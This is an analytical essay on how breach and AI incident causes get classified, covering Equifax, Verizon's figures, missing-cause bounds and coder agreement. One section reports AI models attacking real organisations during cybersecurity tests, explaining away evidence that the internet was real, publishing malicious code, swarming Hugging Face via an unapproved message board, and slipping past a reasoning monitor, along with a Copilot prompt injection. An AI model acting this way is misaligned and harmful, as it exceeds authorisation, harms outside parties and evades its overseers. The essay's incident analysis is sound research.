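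A second reply is that when an investigation lists twenty factors, each contributing a little, a negligent company can escape responsibility. A regulator who wants to impose a fine has to say which duty the company neglected. This is a fair point against long lists, but investigators can address it by naming specific failings, even if there are several.

### The Equifax breach

Few breaches have had as many official investigations as the 2017 breach at Equifax, a US credit bureau. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published its report in 2018. The majority staff of the House Oversight Committee published a report that December, and a Senate investigations subcommittee published one in March 2019.

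Accounts of the Equifax breach agree on the outline. In March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, free software for building websites, disclosed a serious flaw and released a fix. Equifax used Struts on a website where consumers could dispute errors in their credit files. The US government's cyber emergency team warned the company on 8 March, and the next day Equifax's security staff emailed more than 400 people, telling them to install the fix within 48 hours. Nobody installed it on the dispute site. Intruders got in that May, stayed for 76 days and took data on about 148 million people.

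Several other things had to go wrong. Equifax had no complete inventory of its systems, so its security staff couldn't look up where Struts was running. The GAO found that Equifax's mailing list was out of date and that the people responsible for the site never received the warning. A scan a week later missed the flaw.

Equifax also had a device that inspected encrypted traffic for signs of theft, but its digital certificate had expired, so traffic passed through uninspected. The investigators also differ on how long this had been the case. The House staff wrote that the device had been inactive for 19 months, while the GAO, relying on Equifax officials, wrote that the certificate had expired about 10 months before the breach. When employees replaced the certificate in late July, they noticed suspicious traffic almost immediately.

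Once inside, the intruders found unencrypted usernames and passwords. The dispute site needed only three databases, but Equifax had not separated it from the rest of the network, and the intruders used the passwords to reach 48 others.

| Factor | What would probably have happened without it | Headline cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched flaw | The intruders would have needed another way in | Exploited vulnerability |
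| Incomplete inventory | Staff would have found and fixed the site | Process failure |
| Expired certificate | Staff would have noticed the theft within days or weeks | Monitoring failure |
| Weak network separation | The intruders would have reached 3 databases instead of 51 | Poor system design |
| Passwords stored unencrypted | The intruders would have struggled to move on | Credential abuse |
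| The intruders' decision to attack | No breach, unless someone else found the flaw | Foreign espionage |

The last label became available in February 2020, when US prosecutors charged four members of China's military with the Equifax theft. A database that had classified the case as ordinary crime would have had to change its actor field, although nothing about Equifax's security had changed.

All six labels are defensible because they answer different questions. The flaw explains why the breach happened in 2017 rather than a year earlier, but not why it happened at Equifax, since many organisations used Struts. The Senate investigators compared Equifax with its two main competitors, Experian and TransUnion, which kept inventories of their systems and scanned them more often. The missing inventory is therefore a better answer than the flaw to the question "why Equifax?". The weak separation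 explains why the theft was so large. It was a cause of a breach affecting 148 million people but not of the break-in itself, so even the result of the but-for test depends on how one describes the event.

### First action or any action

A cause's share of breaches can depend heavily on whether analysts count it only when it came first or whenever it occurred. Credential abuse means getting in or moving around with stolen or guessed login details. In the 2026 edition of Verizon's breach report, it was the first known action in 13% of breaches but occurred at some point in 39%. Both figures exclude breaches that began with an error or an insider's Misuse, leaving about 20,000 cases.

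Verizon counted about 2,600 breaches that started with credential abuse and about 7,800 that included it. So in roughly 5,200 cases, the intruders got in another way and used credentials later. The Equifax breach would have been one of these.

A security manager deciding how to keep intruders out needs the 13% figure, which counts breaches by their first known action. Each breach has only one such action, so the shares can't add up to more than 100% and the manager can rank them. In the same data, 31% of breaches started with an exploited vulnerability and 16% with phishing, which makes patching look more urgent than protecting passwords.

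The 39% figure is the better guide to how many breaches stronger logins might have interrupted, because a second login check, such as a code from an app, can stop an intruder who is already inside from reaching the next system. It is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, since some intruders would have found another way. Verizon likewise warns defenders not to neglect stolen credentials just because exploiting flaws is now the most common first action in a breach.

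One breach can count under several actions, so the figures for each action don't show how to divide the credit between remedies. If ten intruders each needed an unpatched flaw and then a stolen password, patching alone would have prevented all ten breaches, and so would better password security.

The two measures can also produce opposite trends. Suppose that 40 of 100 breaches start with a stolen password this year, and no others involve one. Next year, 20 of 100 start with a stolen password and another 30 involve one later. Credential abuse has halved as a first action but risen by a quarter overall. Verizon's figure for credential abuse as a first action fell from 22% to 13% between 2025 and 2026, partly because the analysts changed their list of first actions.

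The "first known action" also depends on how far back investigators can trace the breach. If a criminal infects an employee's home computer, steals a password and sells it to a gang, the company's logs begin with the gang logging in. An investigator who has only those logs will record credential abuse, while one who can also examine the home computer will record malware.

The same choice arises with suppliers. Verizon traces many of the cloud incidents that made headlines in 2025 to missing login checks, stale credentials or accounts with more access than they needed. A customer whose data leaked from a supplier's system could file the incident under "third party" and conclude that nothing could have been done. Filing it under "missing login check" would suggest that the customer might have been able to prevent the leak.

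### The human element

Verizon also reports that 62% of breaches involved a "human element", up from 60% a year earlier, a change its analysts consider too small to deserve much attention. Verizon intends the figure to capture unintentional involvement. It doesn't show that human error causes most breaches, though outsiders often cite it that way.

Employees can be involved in breaches in different ways. One might give a password to a caller who pretends to be from the IT department, another might email a spreadsheet to the wrong customer, and a third might do nothing unusual but have her password stolen and used by criminals to log in. All three cases count as human involvement in some sense, but only the employee who sent the spreadsheet causes a breach by making a mistake. Better call-handling rules might prevent the first breach, a delay on outgoing mail might prevent the second, and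 a second login check might prevent the third. A company can't choose between these remedies using a single figure that combines all three cases.

In the same edition, social actions appeared in 21% of breaches and errors made up 8%, so about half of the human element must come from elsewhere. Much of the rest probably involves stolen passwords and people who unknowingly ran harmful software.

The category's boundary is also somewhat arbitrary. Breaches through an unpatched flaw can fall outside the 62%, even though somebody wrote the faulty code and somebody else didn't install the fix. The clerk who breaks hospital policy by copying files home is also hard to classify, because she copied the files deliberately but exposed them by accident. The figure is a useful reminder that technical defences have to allow for ordinary human behaviour. Tracking a trend in causes would require a separate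 figure for each type of cause, because a fall in errors could hide a rise in phone scams in the combined figure.

### Causes in AI agent incidents

AI agents add another decision-maker to an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that aviation investigators use to look for causes beyond "pilot error". It sorts the possible causes of an agent incident into three categories and links each to the evidence an investigator would need.

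| Category | What it covers | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the code that connects the model to its tools | A changed system prompt made the chatbot Grok raise a political topic in unrelated conversations | System prompts, technical documentation, records of changes, logs from the connecting code |
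| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information the agent meets | A support agent gives generic advice because it can't reach the customer's order history | User prompts, the outside content the agent read, details of its tools |
| Cognitive errors | Flaws in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | A coding agent overlooks existing code and plans a duplicate | The model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

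Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to mean flaws in an agent's observable behavior, without assuming that it thinks as a person does. These errors are the last step in the causal chain before the harm, and they arise from the system and its context. An investigation that stopped at "the agent misunderstood" would miss those underlying causes, just as a crash investigation would if it stopped at "the pilot misread the dial".

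Public records rarely contain enough evidence to show why a model failed. Ezell and colleagues examine the flaw that let a crafted email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The public advisories show that an attacker could put hidden instructions in an inbox and that Copilot's filters missed them. They don't show whether the model mistook the instructions for a legitimate request or recognised them as suspicious and complied anyway. A developer would try to fix the first problem by marking the source of each instruction more clearly, and the second by training the model to refuse. An investigator would need the model's reasoning and the intermediate prompts to know which had occurred.

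Even a developer with all the records can struggle to identify a single cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected that several training changes had caused the problem in combination, although each had looked beneficial on its own. This is close to what Leveson describes, since each change may have been sound by itself.

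Some of the categories overlap. For example, a poorly specified reward in training is part of the system, but it also defines the agent's task. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to choose the category that best helps them find a remedy. This is sensible for an investigation but causes problems for statistics, because two analysts with different remedies in mind will code the same factor differently.

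The framework's three categories for agents also have no obvious place for a rushed launch, a misunderstanding with a contractor or a manager who ignored warnings, the factors Leveson would most want investigators to find. The aviation scheme that inspired the framework has separate levels for supervision and for the organisation as a whole.

### The cybersecurity tests at Anthropic

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but an error in the set-up had left it connected. The same outside partner had built all four tests.

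Anthropic's September assessment described how the models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. An unreleased research model checked whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded it was a replica, and stopped its attack once it realised the mistake. Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept stating that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they weren't.

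The main factors fit into the framework roughly as follows:

| Category | Factors |
|---|---|
| System | The instruction that there was no internet access; the absence of the usual safeguards against cyberattacks; whatever in training made the models prone to explain evidence away |
| Contextual | The open internet connection; no stated limits on where to search; a fictional company with a real company's name |
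| Cognitive | Misreading signs that the internet was real; attacking a company known to be real without checking whether this was allowed |
| No obvious place | A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner; nobody checked the connection beforehand or watched the tests as they ran |

Anthropic changed which of these causes it emphasised. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, described the events as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. The models had received false information and had, "arguably reasonably", believed it. Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew that reading and attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness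 in pursuing a task. It acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

The later account rests on better evidence, partly because Anthropic's researchers could restart a model partway through an incident, change its input and observe what it did next. This is close to a direct but-for test, which breach investigators can almost never run. They can't, for example, replay the 2017 Equifax breach with a valid certificate in place.

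When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often once the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. The missing information about authorisation therefore seems to have mattered a good deal for Opus 4.7, whereas the false instruction explains less of what Mythos 5 did. The most reassuring part of the July account was that the research model had stopped by itself in the real incident, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

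Another comparison kept the situation roughly constant and changed the model. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If the environment were the only cause, the rates should have been similar. However, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this experiment, so the 30% rate may be a poor guide to how they would act on the real internet.

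It is also unclear why the newer models did better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disagree about whether the models were better trained or more aware of being tested. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

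Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents in its own tests would have happened without the accidental internet connection, which would make that misconfiguration a but-for cause. But fixing it wouldn't prevent every incident of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the institute's staff deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in their test, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

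The right label is both failure and operator error, recorded in different places. The incidents fit the definition of a failure because the models did something that neither Anthropic nor its partner intended, and nobody was using or attacking them to harm real companies. The model doesn't have to be solely at fault to meet that definition. The misconfigured connection, the prompt and the lack of monitoring are contributing factors, and at least the connection was also a cause. Operator error alone would be an incomplete label, even though the models were told to attack and were misinformed about the target. Even in its lenient July account, Anthropic thought that the trouble Mythos 5 went to would probably have made a human participant realise that this was no longer just an exercise.

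The models got into some of the systems through weak passwords, so a victim's security team could reasonably record the cause as credential abuse by an outsider. The AI developer, its testing partner and the victim could then each correctly record a different cause for the same event.

Public records have tended to keep the simplest explanation of the incidents. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, attributes the harm to a malfunction "due to misconfiguration of test environments". The entry covers only the three incidents disclosed in July. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* appeared after the September assessment but still blames the test environment, adding that the model believed what it was told, an inference Anthropic had just withdrawn. An analyst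 who counted causes from either page would record a set-up error and miss the models' part in the incidents.

Language models that code incidents could make this mistake in a less obvious way. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. For the same reason, an automated coder given the same transcript might record "false information in the prompt" as the cause. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is a self-report, and coders need to check it against what the model did.

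### Who names the cause

People and companies have stronger reasons than a language model to give a convenient explanation. A breached company can seem unlucky rather than negligent if it blames a sophisticated foreign attacker instead of admitting that it ignored audits. Blaming an employee is also convenient, because the company can dismiss them and announce that it has fixed the problem.

In October 2017, Equifax's former chief executive, Richard Smith, told Congress that one individual had failed to pass on the instruction to install the Struts fix. The day before, Equifax had fired Graeme Payne, a senior manager, for not forwarding the email about it. Payne was one of more than 400 recipients, and he told House investigators that nobody had asked him to forward it. The investigators put much more weight on the company's outdated systems and unclear lines of responsibility. A database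 that relied on Smith's testimony would have listed the breach under human error.

Companies can also have a financial incentive not to blame a foreign government for an attack. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck, arguing that an attack by the Russian state fell under their exclusion for acts of war. Merck eventually won in court, but other companies had reason to worry that naming a foreign government could jeopardize their own insurance claims.

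Independent investigators can correct a company's own account of a breach. In 2022 the US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, to examine major cyber incidents. The board investigated a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email. That September, Microsoft published a post describing a technical accident in which the key had probably leaked through a file saved after a system crash. The board learned that Microsoft had no evidence that the file contained the key, and Microsoft corrected the post in March 2024. The board concluded that the company still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key, and that its security culture was inadequate.

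The board couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, and some of its members worked for companies that competed with those under review. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all of its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone networks.

Aviation has a better model. The US National Transportation Safety Board can issue subpoenas, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, so naming a cause doesn't directly decide who pays. The board publishes a probable cause and the contributing factors for each accident, so statisticians can count accidents by probable cause without discarding the other factors.

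Several people want something similar for AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then called for independent investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview employees and search the training data for similar behaviour. The researchers might also retrain a model without parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears, which is another form of the but-for test. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

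According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had believed that one or two agents carried out the attack, but METR found about 700. Some 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files on an unapproved message board. One badly behaved agent couldn't account for that, so investigators would also have to ask how the agents came to share information and why nobody stopped them.

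IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Senator Josh Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation into OpenAI's role and sent the company 16 questions. In November, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a proposal for a permanent body.

An outside reviewer's independence depends partly on the terms of access. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's October review of part of an Anthropic risk report, or to redact any passage. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions, but they worked only from the company's own report. For the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic agreed to much wider access, including transcripts from outside the incident period and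 employees free to share confidential information.

Good investigations are also too rare to show a trend. The Cyber Safety Review Board completed three reviews in three years. Its members chose prominent cases and looked for organisational failings that organisations would seldom mention when reporting their own breaches. If AI investigators do the same, poor management will be recorded mostly in the incidents they examine, and the share of recorded causes attributed to poor management will rise with the number of investigations.

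## When the cause is not reported

Few breaches are investigated as thoroughly as Equifax's. For most others, the public learns the cause only if the breached organisation states it in its notice, and US organisations do this much less often than they used to.

### The decline in stated causes

The Identity Theft Resource Center checks whether each notice includes the "attack vector", meaning how the data got out, such as through phishing or a misaddressed email. It counts "data compromises", a slightly wider category than breaches, because it includes data left exposed without evidence that anyone took it. The figures below come from the center's *2024 Data Breach Report* (2025) and *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026) and, for 2026, from The HIPAA Journal's *Report Shows Surge in Malicious Insider Incidents; Mega Data Breaches* (2026).

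| Period | Compromises | With a stated cause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,278 | 1,276 | Almost 100% |
| 2020 | 1,107 | 1,105 | Almost 100% |
| 2021 | 1,859 | 1,737 | 93% |
| 2022 | 1,798 | 1,078 | 60% |
| 2023 | 3,202 | 1,752 | 55% |
| 2024 | 3,158 | 1,093 | 35% |
| 2025 | 3,322 | 998 | 30% |
| First half of 2026 | 1,803 | 425 | 24% |

The total tripled between 2020 and 2025, yet fewer notices had a stated cause at the end than at the start.

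The Center's older figures are consistent with its statement that 24% is the lowest rate it has ever recorded, but not with its claim that nearly all notices gave a cause in 2019 and earlier. Its *Breach Statistics 2005*, a table that runs to 2016, lists "unknown attributes" for 29% to 38% of breaches in each year from 2009 to 2013. *Data Breaches: The Insanity Continues*, a Finextra blog post on the 2009 figures, also mentions a lack of public information about how a third of breaches occurred. In 2018 the Center filed 376 of 1,251 breaches under "Unauthorized Access", a label that gives readers almost no idea of the method, according to its *Multi-Year Data Breach Chart* (2019).

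Part of the drop in 2022 may also come from the Center's coding. Between 2021 and 2022, cyberattacks under "Other" fell from 424 to 17, while those under "Not Specified" rose from 110 to 694. Unusual methods are unlikely to have nearly vanished in the same year that notices became vague. If the "Other" attacks were ones with no useful detail, the share of notices with a usable cause was about 86% in 2020, 71% in 2021 and 59% in 2022. On that assumption, the decline is still large, but it starts from a lower share and is less sudden.

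The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) also shows the share of breaches whose method could not be determined rising, from 23% in 2022 to 34% in the first half of 2026. These percentages are much lower than the Center's because the Clearinghouse accepts "hacking" as a method, while the Center requires the type of hacking to be specified.

The Clearinghouse attributes most of its increase in unknown causes to state agencies, which increasingly publish a summary table without the letter that victims received. The share of breaches with a public letter fell from 70% to 62%. That drop could explain at most 8 of the 11 percentage points by which unknown causes rose, even if every letter gave a clear cause and every breach without a letter had an unknown one. The letters must also have become less informative, and the Clearinghouse found that the share it couldn't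 classify from a full letter had more than doubled.

### Why organisations leave the cause out

James E. Lee, the Center's president, blames the law. He argues in SC Media's *Transparency lacking amid record high data breach incidence* that most states don't require enough information in a notice, and that even states with strong laws often lack the means to enforce them. This explains why a company can leave out the cause, but not why so many companies started doing so after 2020, since Lee doesn't suggest that the laws were stricter before.

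Fear of lawsuits fits the timing better. A company that admits to an unpatched flaw in its breach notice gives plaintiffs evidence of negligence. The HIPAA Journal says the reason for the 2022 drop is unclear, but mentions the growing number of lawsuits after breaches as one theory. In May 2020, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs a security firm's report on its 2019 breach. The order showed other companies that plaintiffs could obtain their written investigations too. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) and found that lawyers often restrict what investigators write down and who may see it.

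Troy Hunt, who runs Have I Been Pwned, a site where people can check whether their data has leaked, has seen something similar from outside. For *Here's Why Data Breach Disclosure is so Hard* (2026), he had the AI model Claude analyse his emails to 73 breached organisations since 2018 and a sample of the replies. Claude found delays, denials and a lot of involvement by lawyers. This evidence is weaker because Hunt had formed his view before he asked for the analysis, and many of the emails are about whether a breach happened, not how.

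The risk of lawsuits is probably one reason organisations leave the method out of breach notices, but nobody has measured how much it matters. Shareholders as well as customers can sue publicly traded companies, so one might expect these companies to disclose less. In 2024 they left the method out of 74% of their cyberattack notices, slightly more than the 69% for other organisations. Across all types of compromise they left it out less often (55% against 66%), because more of their compromises were accidents, which organisations nearly always explain.

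Some organisations don't know the cause. One of Hunt's correspondents twice reported no sign of a breach, then found an exposed database server within weeks of receiving the leaked data. But most have had some time to look. Among the 2025 notices for which the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse had both a breach date and a report date, the most common gap was 91 to 180 days.

### What missing causes do to a percentage

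Suppose 24% of notices state a cause and half of those name phishing. Out of 100 notices, 12 name phishing, 12 name something else and 76 give no cause. Without an assumption about those 76 breaches, phishing's true share could be anywhere from 12%, if none of them involved phishing, to 88%, if all of them did.

In general, if a fraction *s* of notices state a cause, and a fraction *x* of those name cause X, then

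true share of X = *s* × *x* + (1 − *s*) × *y*

where *y* is the share of X among the notices without a cause. Nobody knows *y*, so the lower bound sets it to 0 and the upper bound sets it to 1. The distance between the bounds is always 1 − *s*, the fraction of notices without a cause. Collecting ten times as many notices of the same kind wouldn't narrow it at all.

An analyst who publishes "50% phishing" has assumed that phishing is as common among breaches without a stated cause as among the others. A weaker assumption gives a more believable answer. If phishing caused between a quarter and three-quarters of the unexplained breaches, it caused between 31% and 69% of all breaches.

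The Center's real phishing figures are also inconclusive. It counted 251 phishing cases in the first half of 2025 (*2025 H1 Data Breach Report*, 2025) and 157 in the first half of 2026. As a share of stated causes, phishing fell from 46% to 37%. But depending on how many of the unspecified cyberattacks and compromises of unknown type were phishing, it made up between 14% and 83% of all compromises in the first period and between 9% and 85% in the second. Its share of all compromises may therefore have fallen or risen sharply. The HIPAA Journal nevertheless calls phishing "by far the main cause of cyberattacks", although 972 of about 1,260 cyberattacks had no stated method.

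These bounds cover only compromises that someone reported. Unreported ones add further uncertainty.

### Why causes are not missing at random

Missing causes would do little harm if organisations left them out at random, because the remaining notices would still be a fair sample. The Center's figures for 2024 show that they don't:

| Broad type | Compromises | Specific cause missing | Share missing |
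|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 2,525 | 1,756 | 70% |
| System or human error | 310 | 21 | 7% |
| Physical attack | 33 | 0 | 0% |
| Unknown | 288 | 288 | 100% |

Of the 1,093 notices with a specific cause, 289 (26%) involved errors. Counting only these notices overstates the share of compromises caused by error. The Center classified 310 compromises as errors, which is 10% of the total, and the share would be only 19% even if every compromise of unknown type were also an error.

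An organisation that emails a spreadsheet to the wrong person knows the cause as soon as it discovers the breach. After a break-in, someone has to work out the method from logs, which the intruder may have deleted. The organisation may also be embarrassed to report the method. Some methods are easier to identify than others. Ransomware usually comes with a ransom demand, but a criminal who logs in with a stolen password can look like an employee.

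The pattern also changes over time. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, cyberattacks without a stated method barely increased, from 965 to 972, but compromises of unknown type rose from 218 to 402. The latest fall in transparency therefore comes almost entirely from cases where the Center can't tell an attack from an accident. An analyst who corrected the 2026 figures using the 2024 pattern would miss this shift.

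### The reported surge in insiders

In July 2026, the Center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) announced a sevenfold increase in insider wrongdoing, and attributed it to layoffs at technology companies and recruitment by foreign states. These are the counts with their denominators:

| | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Insider events | 3 | 21 |
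| Share of all compromises | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Share of those with a stated cause | 0.3% | 4.9% |

The increase remains whichever denominator one uses. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the 2025 rate would produce one or two events in half a year and there were 21. The increase may reflect a change in the records rather than in the number of events that occurred.

The 2025 data includes 2,324 notices without a stated cause. If insiders caused just 39 of those breaches, fewer than 2%, the true insider total for 2025 was 42, which matches the pace of early 2026 (assuming the 2026 count misses no insiders). The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found a similar number of insider events in the first half of 2026, 23 out of 1,969. This supports the Center's count for 2026, though the two organisations read many of the same notices. The Clearinghouse's report has no matching count for 2025,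 so it is not evidence of an increase.

In *A Peak Behind the Numbers* (2026), its podcast on the report, the Center wrongly claimed that malicious employees had never caused more than three reported breaches in any earlier year. Its 2019 chart lists 102 cases of "Insider Theft" in 2008, 87 in 2017 and 40 in 2018. The tables of causes in its 2024 report, which go back to 2019, have no row for insiders. The Center's coders may have stopped using the category and later resumed, which would produce a surge in recorded cases without any change in employees' behaviour.

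The full report is more careful than the press release. Digital Transactions' *2026 May Become an Ominous Year for ID Theft* (2026) quotes a passage from it in which the Center acknowledges that better detection may explain some of the jump. The figures support the claim that the Center identified more insider events in six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. They can't show that insiders caused more breaches, and there are far too few cases to identify layoffs as the reason. Verizon's analysts sensibly don't analyse samples smaller than five, and they give no counts or percentages for samples under 30. Under those rules, nobody would publish a percentage breakdown of the 21 insiders' motives or compare it with one for the three in 2025.

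### Unknown, other and not applicable

A blank cause field can mean that nobody knows the cause, that the cause isn't on the list, or that the question doesn't apply to the incident. VERIS has a separate value for each case.

Verizon treats "Unknown" as unmeasured, so it leaves these records out of the sample when it calculates a percentage. Suppose that, of 100 breaches, 30 began with a stolen password, 20 with phishing and 10 with a method that VERIS doesn't list, while the method in the other 40 is unknown. Verizon would count stolen passwords as 30 of the 60 breaches with a known method, or 50%.

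Leaving unknowns out of the percentage is better than treating "unknown" as a kind of cause, but it makes the missing records easy to overlook. If the unknowns doubled from 40 to 80 out of 100 records the next year, and stolen passwords accounted for 10 of the remaining 20, the published share would still be 50%. The true share could have been anywhere from 30% to 70% in the first year, and from 10% to 90% in the second. A reader needs the number of unknowns beside the percentage to see the difference.

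"Other" means that the coder knows the value but VERIS has no code for it, or a chart has no separate bar for it. These records stay in the sample because the coder knows that the method wasn't a stolen password. Entering the 40 unknown cases as "Other" would cut the share of stolen passwords from 50% to 30% and make the data look complete. The Center's 424 "Other" cyberattacks in 2021 may be a real example of this mistake.

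Records marked "not applicable" belong in some calculations but not in others. For example, a breach without malware counts when calculating the share of breaches that involved ransomware, but not when calculating the share of malware that was ransomware. AI incident records also need to distinguish "not applicable" from "unknown". The method of attack is not applicable when a chatbot gives bad advice in ordinary use, but it is unknown when someone manipulated the chatbot and nobody found out how.

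### Selecting the well-documented cases

Verizon also removes records with too little detail before its analysts calculate anything. In the 2024 DBIR, an incident needed at least seven coded values across 34 fields, such as the type of actor or the asset affected. Confirmed breaches were exempt from this rule, as were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic. Every incident also needed at least one known action category, such as Hacking or Error.

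The filter is meant to exclude records that are no use for studying causes, such as those with only a date and a victim's name. But it can distort the shares of causes if some are easier to document than others. Suppose there are 100 ransomware incidents and 100 password-guessing incidents, none of them confirmed breaches. Ransomware attacks tend to have several stages, each of which adds codes to the record, so 80 of them might pass the filter, compared with 20 of the password-guessing incidents. Ransomware would then make up 80% of the sample instead of 50%.

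The exemption protects confirmed breaches from this bias, but they still need a known action to be included. If organisations explain their errors but not their break-ins, this requirement will remove mostly break-ins and raise the share of errors, as in the Center's data. The effect may be smaller for Verizon because some of its cases come from investigators who have seen the evidence. Verizon could show how much the requirement matters by publishing how many records it removes from each source.

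### Inferred causes in AI records

AI incident databases have less information than either organisation. A journalist can report that a robotaxi drove into floodwater, but finding out whether its sensors missed the water or its software misjudged the depth requires the logs, which the operator holds and has little reason to publish.

Misuse is often easier to recognise from outside than the technical cause of a failure. A fake video of a politician is evidence of misuse even if nobody knows which program made it. A failure can be just as obvious while its cause remains hidden. If an analyst drops every incident without a stated cause, misuse will tend to be overrepresented in what is left, much as errors are in breach notices. Among failures, the known causes will come mostly from cases that a researcher could test or a company chose to explain. Outsiders can measure bias in a public face-recognition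 service more easily than a badly set threshold in a council's traffic camera.

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy lets annotators infer the cause instead. In Pittaras and McGregor's first 41 incidents, annotators assigned an average of 1.2 labels for the system's goal, 2.4 for its technology and 3.8 for the technical causes of the failure. Causes received the most labels even though they are the hardest part to establish and annotators had the least direct evidence for them. Some incidents have several causes, but some of those labels are probably alternative explanations for the same failure.

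Labelling causes as "known" or "potential" is better than leaving the field blank or guessing without saying so. Annotators are also supposed to link each label to a passage in the reports and write down their reasoning, so that someone else can check it. The labels also allow a rough version of the bounds. Distributional bias has 39 known labels and 25 potential ones, so it contributed to at least 39 of the labelled incidents if the known labels are all correct, and to at most 64 if the annotators listed every cause that might apply.

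But "known" records how sure the annotator is, not how the cause was found. A cause can be labeled "known" whether it comes from an engineer's published analysis of a crash or an expert's confident inference from a news story. Annotators also consult earlier labels on similar incidents, so a cause can go from "potential" to "known" without any new evidence.

The warning that a cause is only potential can also get lost later. Suppose an annotator marks 100 failures as potentially due to limited training data and is right about 60 of them. A researcher downloads the labels, drops the column that separates known from potential causes, and publishes a chart with all 100 cases. Forty of them are wrong, and readers of the chart can't tell. A company might then spend money on more training data when its real problem is a faulty threshold. A language model that codes incidents could create the same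 problem faster if its instructions require it to choose a cause for every article, even those that don't give one.

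## Whether two coders give the same answer

Two people can read the same incident report and choose different causes. If this happens often, a database's figures on causes depend partly on who coded which reports. Researchers test for this by having two coders label the same incidents separately and counting the matches.

### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of incidents that both coders put in the same category. In this invented example, two coders sort 100 incidents into misuse and failure:

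| | Coder B: misuse | Coder B: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: misuse | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Coder A: failure | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 incidents, so percent agreement is 85%. But both coders chose misuse almost nine times out of ten, so they would have agreed on most incidents even if each had handed out the same labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

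kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

By chance, both coders would choose misuse for 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.56% of incidents and failure for 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.56%. Chance agreement is therefore 78.12%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.7812) ÷ (1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31. A kappa of 1 means the coders always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which incidents are failures. Coder A chose failure for 12 incidents and coder B for 13, but they agreed on only five of the 20 that at least one of them chose. Anyone who read the failures to learn what goes wrong with AI systems would therefore read a mostly different set of cases depending on whose labels they used.

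Kappa also depends on how common the categories are. If misuse and failure were equally common, the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. Kappa may therefore fall from one year to the next only because one category has become dominant, so researchers should publish the full table as well as the kappa.

The labels for kappa values are conventions. A kappa of 0.31 is "poor" on the scale in Third Bit's *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability*, a lesson for researchers, but "fair" on the scale that MIT uses. It is better to ask what the study needs, as *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through ICA* (2020) recommends. The coders in the example agree well enough to establish that misuse is more common than failure, but not well enough to study the failures.

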